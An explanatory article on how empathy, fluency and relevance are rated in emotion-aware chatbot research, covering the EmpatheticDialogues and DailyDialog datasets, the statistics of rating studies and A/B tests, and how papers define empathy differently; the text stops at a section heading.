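# Rating empathy, fluency and coherence in emotion-aware chatbots: what the scores measure and where they mislead

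## Emotion-aware chatbots and the conversations they are tested on

An emotion-aware chatbot is a program that infers what its user is feeling and uses that to choose or write its reply. If a user types that she has just lost her job, the chatbot should not respond with a cheerful question about her weekend. Most of the systems in the research literature are open-domain, meaning they can talk about any subject, unlike a program that only books tickets. Early conversational programs such as ELIZA, from 1966, followed hand-written rules. By 2019 researchers were training neural networks on public collections of conversations and judging the results mainly by asking people to score replies from 1 to 5 for empathy, fluency and relevance. Those scores depend heavily on how the chatbots work and which conversations they are tested on.

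### From the user's message to the reply

The usual design starts from the context, the part of the conversation that precedes the reply. A neural network turns the context into a vector, a long list of numbers that summarises it. A classifier converts the vector into a probability for each emotion on a fixed list, such as 0.4 for "sad" and 0.2 for "disappointed". The program then passes either the most likely label or a vector to a reply generator, which produces the reply word by word. Some systems have no generator and instead choose from a store of human-written replies, returning the one whose vector best matches the context.

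Researchers have combined the classifier and the generator in several ways. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) puts the predicted label in front of the input, so "I finally got promoted!" becomes "proud I finally got promoted!" *MoEL* (Lin, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) gives each of 32 emotions its own decoder, the part of the network that writes the reply, and blends the decoders' outputs in proportion to the classifier's probabilities. *CAiRE* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) trains a single pretrained language model jointly to write the reply, tell the right reply from a wrong one, and detect the emotion.

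Training works much the same way in all three. The classifier learns to assign high probability to the label in the dataset, and the generator learns to assign high probability to the gold response, the reply a human gave at that point in the conversation. Neither objective measures empathy. The generator learns to imitate the human listeners in its data, so what it learns about empathetic replies depends almost entirely on the dataset.

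### What psychologists mean by empathy

Empathy involves more than detecting an emotion. Psychologists usually separate cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's state of mind, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. *Convergent Neural Correlates of Empathy and Anxiety During Socioemotional Processing* summarizes the two as "I understand what you feel" and "I feel what you feel". Many accounts add being moved to help, but they use different names for it. *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (Welivita and Pu, 2020) follows neuroscientists who call it compassion, while *Empathy and psychopathology in children and adolescents* treats it as part of sympathy. The psychologist Daniel Batson found eight definitions of empathy in use, according to *An emotion-differentiated perspective on empathy with the emotion specific empathy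 questionnaire*.

Chatbot research mostly overlooked these distinctions. In *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) classified 48 papers by how they described empathy, and found that 28 gave a vague description or none. They argue that researchers generally assumed a system was empathetic if it recognised the user's emotion and answered in a matching tone.

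An example from Lahnala and colleagues shows what emotion classification leaves out. A patient recovering from a heart attack tells a counsellor that a certain pain scares him, and the counsellor replies that the pain reminds the patient of the attack. An emotion classifier would return "afraid", which the patient has already said. The counsellor inferred the reason for the fear, which takes cognitive empathy. Psychologists can test this by comparing a listener's inference with the speaker's own report of what he was thinking and feeling. Lahnala and colleagues knew of no language-technology research that had done so.

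### EmpatheticDialogues

Rashkin and colleagues built the dataset EmpatheticDialogues because conversation models of the time learned from internet text, which includes callous replies, and because they knew of no benchmark for empathetic conversation. They hired 810 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker picked an emotion word and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. The workers then paired up for two short chats. In the first, one worker (the speaker) talked about their situation and the other (the listener) responded. They swapped roles for the second. Neither worker saw the other's emotion word or written situation, so the listener knew only what the speaker said in the chat.

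The resulting dataset has 24,850 conversations under 32 emotion labels, with an average of 4.31 utterances per conversation and 15.2 words per utterance. After the first rounds of collection, the researchers steered workers towards neglected labels. The final spread is fairly even, from 5.1% of the training conversations for "surprised" to 1.9% for "faithful". When the researchers split the data into training and test sets, they kept all conversations based on one speaker's situations in the same set, which left 2,547 conversations for testing. The median worker took part in 8 conversations but the mean was 61, so a minority of workers wrote a large part of the dataset.

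In a typical four-utterance conversation, the speaker's word was "afraid" and the situation was noises around the house at night. The speaker mentioned the strange noises, and the listener said that was scary and asked what they might be. The speaker said that not knowing was the cause of the anxiety, and the listener was sorry to hear it and wished they could help. A classifier that answered "anxious" would be counted wrong, because "anxious" is a separate label among the 32, as is "terrified".

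Welivita and Pu sorted 521 listener sentences from this dataset by hand. They found that 24% were questions and 22% acknowledged what the speaker had said, while about 5% expressed sympathy and less than 7% offered suggestions or advice. Listeners mostly show that they are following the story. The wish to help, the part of empathy that psychologists call compassion or sympathy, has little room to appear because about 77% of the conversations have at most four turns.

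*The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) notes that each conversation in the dataset comes with an emotion, a situation and the two roles, but no label for how empathetic the replies are. Rashkin and colleagues told the workers to be empathetic and checked samples from the busiest ones.

Debnath and Conlan (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement*, object that this establishes very little, because no method exists to confirm that the exchanges are empathetic. They also point out that labels such as "prepared" and "faithful" are doubtful as emotions, and that about 5% of the prompts contain the exact label word, which gives a classifier the answer in those cases. Their main objection is a strong argument against treating the listeners' replies as a standard of empathy, but a weaker one against using the speakers' stories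 as test prompts, which only have to be believable accounts of emotional events.

A researcher can use the dataset to give a system a stranger's account of an event, withhold the emotion label, and compare the system's reply with the one a human gave. The stories cover joy and pride as well as distress, so a study of emotional support has to select from them. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), for example, used only conversations that began from negative emotions such as sadness, fear and shame. Speakers did not report whether they felt understood when the data was collected, so the dataset cannot show whether a listener got the feeling right. It also cannot represent people who turn to a chatbot in real need, because its speakers were paid workers recalling an episode on request.

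### DailyDialog

*DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) gathered existing conversations, whereas Rashkin and colleagues commissioned new ones. Li, Su and colleagues crawled websites where English learners practise everyday dialogue, removed duplicates and dialogues with more than two speakers, and corrected the spelling with software. This left 13,118 dialogues with an average of 7.9 turns, nearly twice the length of those in EmpatheticDialogues. For example, a customer talks to a salesman, or two students compare summer trips. The conversations are samples for language learners, so any feelings in them belong to invented characters.

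Three annotators with a background in dialogue and communication theory labelled every utterance as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or "other". The first six are the emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman regards as universal. After practising on 100 dialogues, the annotators labelled the whole set separately and reached 78.9% agreement. They resolved differences by majority or by labelling again. Li and colleagues do not say whether they corrected the agreement figure for chance. The correction matters here because one label is much more common than the others. Two people who assigned emotion labels at random in the proportions below would agree about 71% of the time.

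| Label | Utterances | Share of all utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 85,572 | 83.10% |
| Happiness | 12,885 | 12.51% |
| Surprise | 1,823 | 1.77% |
| Sadness | 1,150 | 1.12% |
| Anger | 1,022 | 0.99% |
| Disgust | 353 | 0.34% |
| Fear | 174 | 0.17% |

The published table lists 74 utterances for fear, which is a misprint for 174. Only 174 fits the percentages beside it and brings the total to 102,979 utterances, which is also the total for the dataset's separate labels for speakers' intentions. *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Augustine, Pryor and colleagues, 2022) reprinted the wrong figure.

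Even with 174 utterances, fear is too rare to test well. Li and colleagues randomly set aside 1,000 dialogues for testing, which would contain about 13 fearful utterances. The five emotions other than happiness together make up 4.4% of the data. Some labels are also plainly wrong. Augustine and colleagues found "What a thrilling trip!" labelled as fear, while a patient's statement to his doctor that he is afraid of needles is labelled as having no emotion. Classifying such lines correctly lowers a classifier's score.

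Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, found that 23.15% of the test pairs, each an utterance and its reply, were identical to pairs in the training data, probably because the language sites share teaching material. One of their models answered "Nice to see you, Patrick" by greeting Bob by name and congratulating him on his team's win, details it could not have inferred from the greeting. When they removed the close duplicates, the model's BLEU-2 score, which measures word overlap with the gold response, fell from about 34 to about 8.

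In *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) still found the flaw, counting 134 exact copies of training dialogues among the 1,000 test dialogues. Human ratings don't protect against this, because a person wrote the memorised reply for exactly that context, and it will probably look both fluent and apt to a rater.

Once its duplicates are removed, DailyDialog can test whether a system can carry on an ordinary conversation. Because each utterance has its own emotion label, it can also test whether a system follows a change of mood from one turn to the next. EmpatheticDialogues cannot test this because it has only one label per conversation. DailyDialog is a poor test of empathy, though, because most of its utterances express none of the six emotions and, as Welivita and Pu observe, nothing guarantees that its replies are empathetic.

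### What general language models changed

The purpose-built systems were tiny by present standards. MoEL had 23.1 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All of them except the word vectors started at random values, so the model learned to put English sentences together from fewer than 20,000 short chats. Asking raters about fluency could catch real failures in a model like that. CAiRE began from a language model already trained on more than 7,000 books, and today's general models are trained on far more text. LLaMA-2-70B, already an old model, has about 3,000 times as many parameters as MoEL.

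General models also need no separate emotion classifier and no emotion label in front of the input, and a written instruction can replace training on EmpatheticDialogues. Any inference about the user's feelings happens inside the network that writes the reply, so evaluators have no intermediate guess to check against a dataset label unless they ask the model for one.

Chatbot replies can now be rated more empathetic than human ones. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) draws on ratings that Welivita and Pu collected for 2,000 contexts from EmpatheticDialogues, each with a human reply and replies from GPT-4, LLaMA-2, Gemini 1.0 and Mixtral. On a scale of bad, okay and good, most replies from every source were rated good, and the models were generally rated more empathetic than the humans. When most replies get the top rating, the scale does little to distinguish one good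 system from another.

Both datasets remain in use as sources of prompts. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a method for scoring generated text with language models, takes conversations from each. For EmpatheticDialogues, it gives the emotion label to the judging models but not to the replying models. Newer benchmarks test longer conversations. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes one, Heart-to-Heart Talk, with 4,650 simulated conversations and 50 companion models. The models often struck an appropriate emotional tone but had trouble staying coherent over a long conversation and remembering the user's needs as they changed, weaknesses that a four-utterance chat is too short to reveal.

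## How a rating study turns responses into scores

Researchers draw conversation contexts from a dataset, collect one reply to each context from every system, and ask people to answer questions about the replies on a scale from 1 to 5. They then average the answers and report them in a table with one row per system. Most published scores for emotion-aware chatbots come from some version of this procedure, and most versions derive from the one Rashkin and colleagues used when they released EmpatheticDialogues.

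### One study from start to finish

Rashkin and colleagues put each system in the listener's place. Like the human listeners, the system received only the conversation so far, and it produced the next utterance. In one conversation, the speaker wrote that someone had come to the door with a gun. A generator trained only on Reddit conversations replied, "I'm not sure if you're joking or not." After fine-tuning (further training) on EmpatheticDialogues, it replied, "Oh no! What did you do?"

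Rashkin and colleagues used 221 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as raters. Each worker scored at least one set of ten replies from different systems, and had to score each reply before seeing the next. The study collected at least 100 ratings per system. Counting every variant in the appendix, it tested 42 systems plus the gold response, so the workers gave at least 4,300 ratings, or about 19 each on average.

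The worker answered three questions about every reply on a scale from 1 to 5. The empathy question asked whether the responses "show understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience". The relevance question asked whether they seemed appropriate to the conversation and on-topic, and the fluency question asked whether the worker could understand them and whether the language seemed accurate. A score of 1 meant "not at all", 3 "somewhat" and 5 "very much", while 2 and 4 had no label.

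Some of the resulting averages appear below. Retrieval systems, which pick a stored human reply, score very differently depending on the collection they pick from.

| System | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, trained on Reddit only | 2.31 ± 0.12 | 2.21 ± 0.11 | 3.89 ± 0.12 |
| Retrieval, trained on Reddit only, Reddit replies | 2.82 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.13 | 4.14 ± 0.10 |
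| Generator, fine-tuned | 3.25 ± 0.12 | 3.33 ± 0.12 | 4.30 ± 0.09 |
| Retrieval, trained on Reddit only, EmpatheticDialogues replies | 3.45 ± 0.12 | 3.55 ± 0.13 | 4.47 ± 0.08 |
| Retrieval, fine-tuned, EmpatheticDialogues replies | 3.76 ± 0.11 | 3.76 ± 0.12 | 4.37 ± 0.09 |
| Gold response | 4.19 ± 0.10 | 4.55 ± 0.07 | 4.68 ± 0.06 |

Empathy scores in the study range from 2.31 for the weakest generator to 4.19 for the human listeners, which is less than half of the 1-to-5 scale. A gap of 0.3 is therefore larger than it looks, but with 100 ratings, chance can produce a gap of about that size.

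### What an average assumes

Averaging assumes equal steps between the answers, but the raters were choosing between phrases that only have an order. Suppose 100 raters all give one system a 3 ("somewhat"), while another system gets fifty 1s ("not at all") and fifty 5s ("very much"). Both average 3.00, but they are equally good only if "somewhat" is as far above "not at all" as it is below "very much". Anyone who thinks a callous reply to a grieving person does more harm than a warm reply does good would prefer the first system.

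Averaging also assumes that raters use the scale alike, so that one person's 3 means the same as another's. Rashkin and colleagues could not guarantee this, but the replies in each set came from different systems, so a harsh worker lowered many systems' scores a little rather than one system's score a lot.

Counts of how many raters gave each answer would help, but papers in this field rarely print them. The ± figures that Rashkin and colleagues report give a rough idea of the spread.

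### How much of a difference is chance

The ± figures are standard errors. With another hundred contexts and another set of raters, the mean would have come out slightly different, and the standard error estimates how far a mean typically lands from the value that an unlimited number of ratings would give. The formula is the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how widely they spread, divided by the square root of the number of ratings:

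SE = s / √n

With about 100 ratings, √n is 10, so a standard error of 0.12 means a standard deviation of about 1.2. That is wide, since ratings spread evenly over all five points would have a standard deviation of 1.4. Raters gave the same system marks from very low to very high, depending on the reply and the person. Fluency ratings for the gold response have only half that spread because most are at the top of the scale. With a mean of 4.68, at least two-thirds of them must have been 5s.

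Now take two of the retrieval systems in the table. Both choose from the same human-written replies in EmpatheticDialogues, and they differ only in whether Rashkin and colleagues fine-tuned them. The fine-tuned system scored 3.76 ± 0.11 on empathy and the other 3.45 ± 0.12. The difference is 0.31. Both means are uncertain, so the uncertainty of the difference combines the two:

√(0.11² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.16

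Dividing 0.31 by 0.16 gives about 1.9, just short of the 1.96 at which researchers conventionally call a difference significant at the 5% level. Two equally good systems would produce a ratio of 1.96 or more, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

The data are consistent with a true difference anywhere from roughly zero to 0.63, so fine-tuning may have done almost nothing or helped a great deal. Missing the significance threshold therefore does not show that the systems are equal. If the true difference were 0.31, the study would have needed a little over 200 ratings per system for an 80% chance of passing the threshold.

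Rashkin and colleagues made the same comparison twice more, with a larger retrieval network and with one built on BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning raised the empathy score by 0.34 in the first case and by 0.28 in the second. Neither difference is significant by itself, since they are only about 1.8 and 1.6 times their standard errors. But the score rose in all three comparisons, and the average increase of 0.31 is about three times its standard error of about 0.10. Although no single comparison establishes it, fine-tuning very probably did make the replies seem more empathetic.

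The best retrieval system in the main comparison, a BERT network with a predicted topic label added before its input, scored 4.03 ± 0.10 on empathy, against 4.19 ± 0.10 for the human listener's reply (the gold response). The gap is 1.1 times its standard error, so the scores don't show a clear difference in empathy between the two. The system also chose its replies from ones human listeners had written.

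Testing many systems also makes false positives more likely. With 42 systems there are 861 pairs, and if all 42 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 43 significant differences. The highest score in a long column, which authors usually print in bold, is likely to belong to a system that is both good and lucky.

### The version that became standard

Later researchers asked the same questions but changed the study design. The 2019 paper *Generating Empathetic Responses by Looking Ahead the User's Sentiment* used 50 dialogues and had three Mechanical Turk workers score each reply. To test MoEL, Lin and colleagues drew 100 dialogues at random, had every system reply to all of them, and assigned three workers to each reply. They also added an A/B test, in which workers saw two systems' replies to the same context in random order and chose the better one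 or called a tie.

Giving every system the same contexts makes comparisons fairer. Some stories are hard to answer well, and in Rashkin and colleagues' design one system could get more of them than another, whereas in MoEL's design every system gets the same ones. But MoEL's design has less variety, because each system's 300 ratings cover only 100 replies. Three ratings of one reply carry less information than ratings of three different replies, so dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 300 would make the means look more precise than they are.

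Lin and colleagues reported no standard errors. On empathy, MoEL scored 3.44, a plain Transformer (the standard neural network for text) scored 3.32, and a Transformer with an added emotion classifier scored 3.36. If the ratings varied as much as those of Rashkin and colleagues and all 300 were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.10, so chance could easily produce MoEL's leads of 0.12 and 0.08. Comparing the systems context by context might have given a more precise test, but this cannot be done from the published averages.

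Other studies soon adopted this design. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *EmpDG*, had three professional annotators score replies to 100 dialogues. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation*, did the same for KEMP, a system that draws on a database of commonsense knowledge. Five years after MoEL, *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) still used 100 contexts, three raters, the questions about empathy, relevance and fluency, and an A/B test. Its raters were graduate students from the research team.

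### Reading an A/B test when ties dominate

An A/B test avoids some of the trouble with averages. Raters compare two replies instead of deciding whether each deserves a 3 or a 4, so a harsh rater and a generous one can agree on which is better. The result is the percentages of wins, losses and ties.

MoEL beat the plain Transformer in 37.3% of judgements, lost in 18.7% and tied in 44%. Against the Transformer with an emotion classifier, it won 36.7%, lost 32.6% and tied 30.7%. These percentages match 300 judgements per comparison, from three workers on each of 100 dialogues, which gives MoEL 112 wins and 56 losses in the first comparison and 110 wins and 98 losses in the second.

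The sign test drops the ties and compares the remaining judgements with tosses of a fair coin. The first comparison has 168 decided judgements. A fair coin would give 84 heads, give or take 6 or 7, and MoEL's 112 wins are far outside that range. The second comparison has 208 decided judgements. A fair coin would give 104 heads, give or take about 7, so 110 wins is unremarkable. The raters clearly preferred MoEL to the plain Transformer but showed no reliable preference for it over the Transformer with a classifier, although the table lists both results as wins for MoEL.

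Most comparisons between two systems can end in ties. In *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) built SEEK, a system that tracks how the speaker's emotion changes from one utterance to the next. They compared it with the system from *MIME* (2020), which varies how far its reply mirrors the user's emotion. On coherence, SEEK won 24.3% of comparisons, lost 17.1% and tied 58.6%.

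The same results can be reported as SEEK winning 59% of the comparisons that had a winner, or as SEEK failing to beat MIME in about three-quarters of all comparisons. The second description better reflects what a user would notice, because raters reported no difference in most conversations. The average coherence scores were also close, at 2.91 for SEEK and 2.84 for MIME.

Whether SEEK's small lead is reliable depends on the number of judgements, which Wang and colleagues do not report. With 300 separate judgements, SEEK would have about 73 wins to 51 losses, right at the 5% significance threshold. With 100 judgements, one per dialogue, it would have about 24 wins to 17 losses, a gap that chance could easily produce. SEEK also won more often than it lost in all twelve comparisons that Wang and colleagues ran, against four systems on three questions, which is some further evidence in its favour.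 However, the twelve comparisons are not independent, since the same SEEK system appears in each, and SEEK never won more than 38.7% of the judgements.

Ties are also ambiguous, because Lin and colleagues told workers to choose a tie when the two replies were "either both good or both bad". A high tie rate could mean that both systems handle most conversations well, or that neither does. The ratings can help show which. SEEK and MIME both averaged below 3 on coherence, so many of their ties were probably between two mediocre replies.

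Researchers also count votes differently. Lin and colleagues' percentages are consistent with counting each judgement separately. *Constructing Emotion Consensus and Utilizing Unpaired Data for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2021), which introduced the Dual-Emp system, took a majority vote on each dialogue instead. If one annotator prefers system A and two call it a tie, counting separately records one win and two ties, while a majority vote records only a tie. *EmpHi* (2022) averaged the results of four annotators for each pair. A difference in tie rates between two papers, such as 40% and 30%, may therefore come only from how the votes were counted.

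### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked together

The scores in these papers can't be combined into one ranking, even though most of the papers use the same dataset, the same 1 to 5 scale and nearly the same questions. Human replies, unlike models, aren't retrained or reconfigured between studies, so their scores should stay roughly the same. But human replies scored 4.68 on fluency with Rashkin and colleagues' raters, 4.56 in *EmpHi*, and only 3.35 with Lin and colleagues' raters, who scored both MoEL and the plain Transformer higher. The Rashkin and Lin results differ by 1.33 points, although both teams recruited raters on Mechanical Turk and asked almost identical questions.

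MoEL's scores also vary. Later papers often include it for comparison, so it has several sets of scores. *Emp-RFT* (2022) alone reports two, one for all contexts and one for contexts with more than one turn.

| Where the scores appear | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 3.44 | 3.70 | 3.47 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 3.47 | 3.88 | 3.68 |
| Li, Li and colleagues | 3.37 | 3.78 | 3.64 |
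| *Constructing Emotion Consensus and Utilizing Unpaired Data for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* | 3.35 | 3.65 | 3.26 |
| *EmpHi* | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.95 |
| *Emp-RFT*, all contexts | 3.25 | 3.73 | 3.49 |
| *Emp-RFT*, multi-turn contexts | 2.97 | 3.44 | 3.30 |

The empathy scores span half a point, and the fluency scores span almost 0.7. Researchers in this field often claim an improvement based on a gain of 0.1.

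Part of the variation comes from the program itself. Later authors usually train their own copy of MoEL from the published code, and the copies differ. Lin and colleagues' version had 23.1 million parameters, while the one in *EmpHi* had 21 million. The differences are larger for EmoPrepend-1. Rashkin and colleagues gave that name to systems pre-trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations, with a separate classifier that puts an emotion label in front of the input. Li, Chen and colleagues used it for a Transformer that learns to classify emotions and write replies at the same time. The generator version of Rashkin and colleagues' system scored 4.36 for fluency in their study, and the Transformer scored 3.71 in the other.

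Scores also depend on which contexts are sampled. In *Emp-RFT*, MoEL's empathy score fell from 3.25 to 2.97 when the study counted only multi-turn conversations, a drop of 0.28 that is larger than most gaps between rival systems. *MIME* reports that MoEL scored higher on empathy and fluency when the user's emotion was negative than when it was positive, so a sample of 100 contexts that happened to include more sad stories would raise its scores.

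Small changes in instructions can also shift the scores. Li, Chen and colleagues labelled the points 1, 3 and 5 "unacceptable", "moderate" and "excellent", and a rater may hesitate to call a clumsy reply unacceptable but readily agree that it shows no understanding at all. Li, Li and colleagues defined empathy as expressing the appropriate emotions, whereas Rashkin and colleagues asked about understanding. In *CARE* (2022), raters saw the user's emotion label and all the systems' replies to a context together, and the instructions encouraged them to compare the replies before grading any. A middling reply then scores higher beside weak replies than beside good ones. Rashkin and colleagues' raters saw only one reply to each context. Studies also differ in who the raters are and how much they agree with one another.

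These differences can make rankings that combine scores from different studies misleading. KEMP scored 3.49 for empathy in its developers' study but 2.80 in Wang and colleagues' study, where SEEK scored 3.02. If SEEK's 3.02 were ranked with the scores from the first study, SEEK would fall well below KEMP, and also below a plain Transformer that scored 3.11 and has no component for emotion.

Subtracting the score of the gold response, which is the human reply, does not correct well for strict or lenient raters either. MoEL's empathy score was 0.49 below the human reply's in Lin and colleagues' study and 0.86 below it in *EmpHi*. Its fluency score was 0.12 above the human reply's in the first study and 0.61 below it in the second. Most of the other papers did not have raters score the human reply, which rules out this correction.

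Rankings within a study are safer, because the systems share the same contexts and raters, but they do not always hold in other studies. Li, Chen and colleagues' raters gave EmpDG a higher empathy score than MoEL, 3.58 to 3.47, while raters in the Dual-Emp study put MoEL ahead, 3.35 to 3.27. MIME scored slightly above MoEL in the Dual-Emp study but 0.29 below it in *EmpHi*. Gaps of about 0.1 between similar systems can arise by chance, so reversals like the one between EmpDG and MoEL are to be expected.

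Two systems with similar rating gains over the same baseline can perform very differently in A/B tests against it. Dual-Emp scored 0.47 higher than MoEL on empathy, and the system in *Emp-RFT* scored 0.53 higher. Both also led MoEL on relevance and fluency. In the A/B tests, however, Dual-Emp beat MoEL on 37% of dialogues and lost on 32%, a margin that chance could produce, while the *Emp-RFT* system won 74.4% and lost 9.3%.

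## What the empathy score asks

Nearly every paper on emotion-aware chatbots reports an "Empathy" score, but raters in different papers answered different questions. Some judged whether a reply showed understanding of the user's feelings, others whether it expressed a fitting emotion or gave the user something to try. A 3.4 in one paper and a 3.4 in another may therefore measure quite different things, even if the raters were equally strict.

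### One heading, several questions

Rashkin and colleagues asked about understanding, but they headed the item "Empathy/Sympathy", which treats understanding someone and feeling sorry for them as one thing.

KEMP's developers asked instead about appropriate emotions. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2024) used almost the same definition in *An Iterative Associative Memory Model for Empathetic Response Generation* to test IAMM, a system that looks for related words across a speaker's utterances. Under this definition, a reply needs only the right tone. "I'm so sorry to hear that" would score well after almost any bad news, even if the chatbot had not identified what the news was.

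*EmpHi* asked raters whether the listener understood and shared the speaker's feeling, and whether the listener could imagine being in the same situation. It also distinguished empathy from sympathy and aimed to avoid the stock reply "I am sorry to hear that", which earlier models usually gave sad speakers and which satisfies KEMP's definition of empathy.

*Emily* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) describes a chatbot meant to turn a user's negative mood into a positive one, and its empathy item includes that aim. A single rater judged whether the system perceived the user's emotional state and then elicited positive emotions. The other definitions leave out the second criterion, which a listener can meet by telling a joke without understanding the person at all. The rater also had to guess whether a reply would elicit positive emotions, because the contexts came from EmpatheticDialogues and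 no user had ever answered the chatbot's reply. On 100 dialogues, Emily scored 3.93 and the human replies scored 4.05. Blender, an open-domain chatbot built for other purposes, scored 3.96.

The SEEK study by Wang and colleagues combined several questions in one score. Raters considered how much the model knew about the speaker's situation and emotion, and whether it responded "empathetically enough" or gave suggestions. A reply that did well on the first part and badly on the second has no obvious score. The second part also relies on the rater's own idea of empathy, which the definition should have supplied.

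An invented example shows how much the wording matters. A user writes that she failed her driving test for the third time today, and that her little brother passed on his first try. The chatbot replies, "Oh no, I'm so sorry! I failed mine twice. Book another one right away and you'll be laughing about this by summer." A rater who took each definition literally might score the reply like this:

| Study | What the rater judges | Score | Reason |
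|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Understanding of the speaker's feelings | 3 | Recognises bad news, misses the humiliation of losing to a younger brother |
| KEMP's developers, Yang and colleagues | Fitting emotion | 4 | Sorrow fits, the cheerful ending less so |
| *EmpHi* | Understanding and sharing the feeling, imagining the situation | 4 | The listener seems to have been through it |
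| *Emily* | Perceiving the emotion, then eliciting a positive one | 2 to 5 | Depends on whether the rater thinks the joke would cheer her up or sting |
| SEEK's developers | Knowing the situation and emotion, responding empathetically or giving suggestions | 5 | Sympathises and suggests a next step |

Another rater could reasonably give different scores, but changing the definition of empathy can by itself change the same reply's score by two points or more. The claim "I failed mine twice" cannot be true of a chatbot, but only a rater who knew that a chatbot wrote the reply would have a reason to object to it.

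Putting empathy scores on a common numerical scale does not make them measure the same thing. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes automatic empathy scorers trained on about 45,000 texts from several datasets, with all the original scores converted to a range from 0 to 1. The texts include replies in conversations and short paragraphs from research on how people react to news stories, where the writers reported their own feelings. A 0.8 for a paragraph would mean that its writer felt a lot for the people in the news, while a 0.8 for a chatbot's reply would mean that a reader found the reply understanding.

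### Instruments that split empathy into parts

Some researchers ask several narrower questions instead of one broad one. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* lists every question from three such instruments, alongside the original item from EmpatheticDialogues.

In EPITOME, from 2020, raters answer three questions about replies to people seeking support on Reddit. They score each reply on each question, with 0 for no communication, 1 for weak and 2 for strong. The question on emotional reactions is whether the reply expresses warmth, compassion or concern. The question on interpretations is whether it communicates an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings, and the question on explorations is whether it tries to find out more about those experiences and feelings.

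In one reply in the EPITOME data, the writer remarked that being alone is difficult and asked whether the person had anyone to reach out to. Experts scored the remark as a weak interpretation because it restated the person's situation and mood. They scored the question as a weak exploration because it was superficial and left the work of support to the person and their friends.

Separate scores can show changes in a system that one combined score would hide. Raamkumar and Loh (2024), in *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems*, scored replies from seven systems on EPITOME's three dimensions. They tested one of the systems, the open language model Vicuna, before and after further training on conversations from EmpatheticDialogues. The training raised its average for interpretations from 1.10 to 1.58, but its average for emotional reactions only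 from 0.81 to 0.90. The model mostly became better at communicating understanding and only slightly warmer.

The Perceived Empathy instrument has nine questions on a 7-point scale. For the first six, raters estimate how much the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. These concern the reply's likely effect on the reader, whereas EPITOME's questions concern the text itself. The other three cover the reply's emotional support, its practical support, and how much effort the responder put into writing it. The effort question is hard to apply to chatbots, since a language model can write a long, careful-looking message in seconds.

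Lend an Ear has six questions on a 5-point scale, and half of them count faults. It draws on research into empathic listening and communication between doctors and patients, and on motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the counsellor mostly reflects the client's own words back. A rater who applied it and EPITOME to the reply about the driving test might give these scores:

| Instrument | Question about the reply | Score | Counts as |
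|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME (0 to 2) | Does it express warmth, compassion or concern? | 2 | Strength |
| EPITOME | Does it communicate understanding of her experiences and feelings? | 1 | Strength |
| EPITOME | Does it try to explore them? | 0 | Strength |
| Lend an Ear (1 to 5) | How far does it validate her emotions? | 2 | Strength |
| Lend an Ear | How far does it encourage her to say more? | 1 | Strength |
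| Lend an Ear | How far does it paraphrase to show understanding? | 1 | Strength |
| Lend an Ear | How much unsolicited advice does it contain? | 4 | Fault |
| Lend an Ear | How far does it shift the focus to the responder? | 3 | Fault |
| Lend an Ear | How far does it dismiss her emotions? | 3 | Fault |

This reply is poor by Lend an Ear's criteria, although it might earn a 5 under SEEK's definition. The definitions differ mainly on advice, which SEEK's raters could reward but Lend an Ear's raters count as a fault if the user did not ask for it. Perceived Empathy has a separate question for practical help, and EPITOME has none. The right approach depends on the user. Someone who has just failed a test may want to vent, while someone who asks what to do next will be irritated by an answer that only reflects their feelings back.

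The definitions also conflict over talking about oneself. For a speaker ashamed of poor grades, Yang and colleagues consider "I have a bad grade and I know how you feel" more likely to be empathetic than "I am so sorry to hear that". A rater using Lend an Ear could mark the first reply down for turning the conversation to the responder. Experts also faulted a supporter in the Lend an Ear conversations who said that everyone wishes things were different. They classed the reply as dismissing the partner's emotions because it treated a personal trouble as something that happens to everybody.

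Raamkumar and Loh proposed going further, with eight questions about each individual reply and six more about the dialogue as a whole. The questions about each reply cover:

- reacting emotionally or mirroring the user's emotions
- exploring the situation further
- trying to understand or interpret it
- sounding judgemental
- showing a lack of interest or concern
- showing genuine concern
- trying to console the user
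- trying to help selflessly, with no expectation of anything in return

Raters would answer on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Raamkumar and Loh left the human evaluation for future work, so how the questions perform with real raters is unknown. The last question seems unlikely to help distinguish between chatbots, because it concerns a motive and raters would probably give every system the same answer.

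### Construct validity and the validated scales

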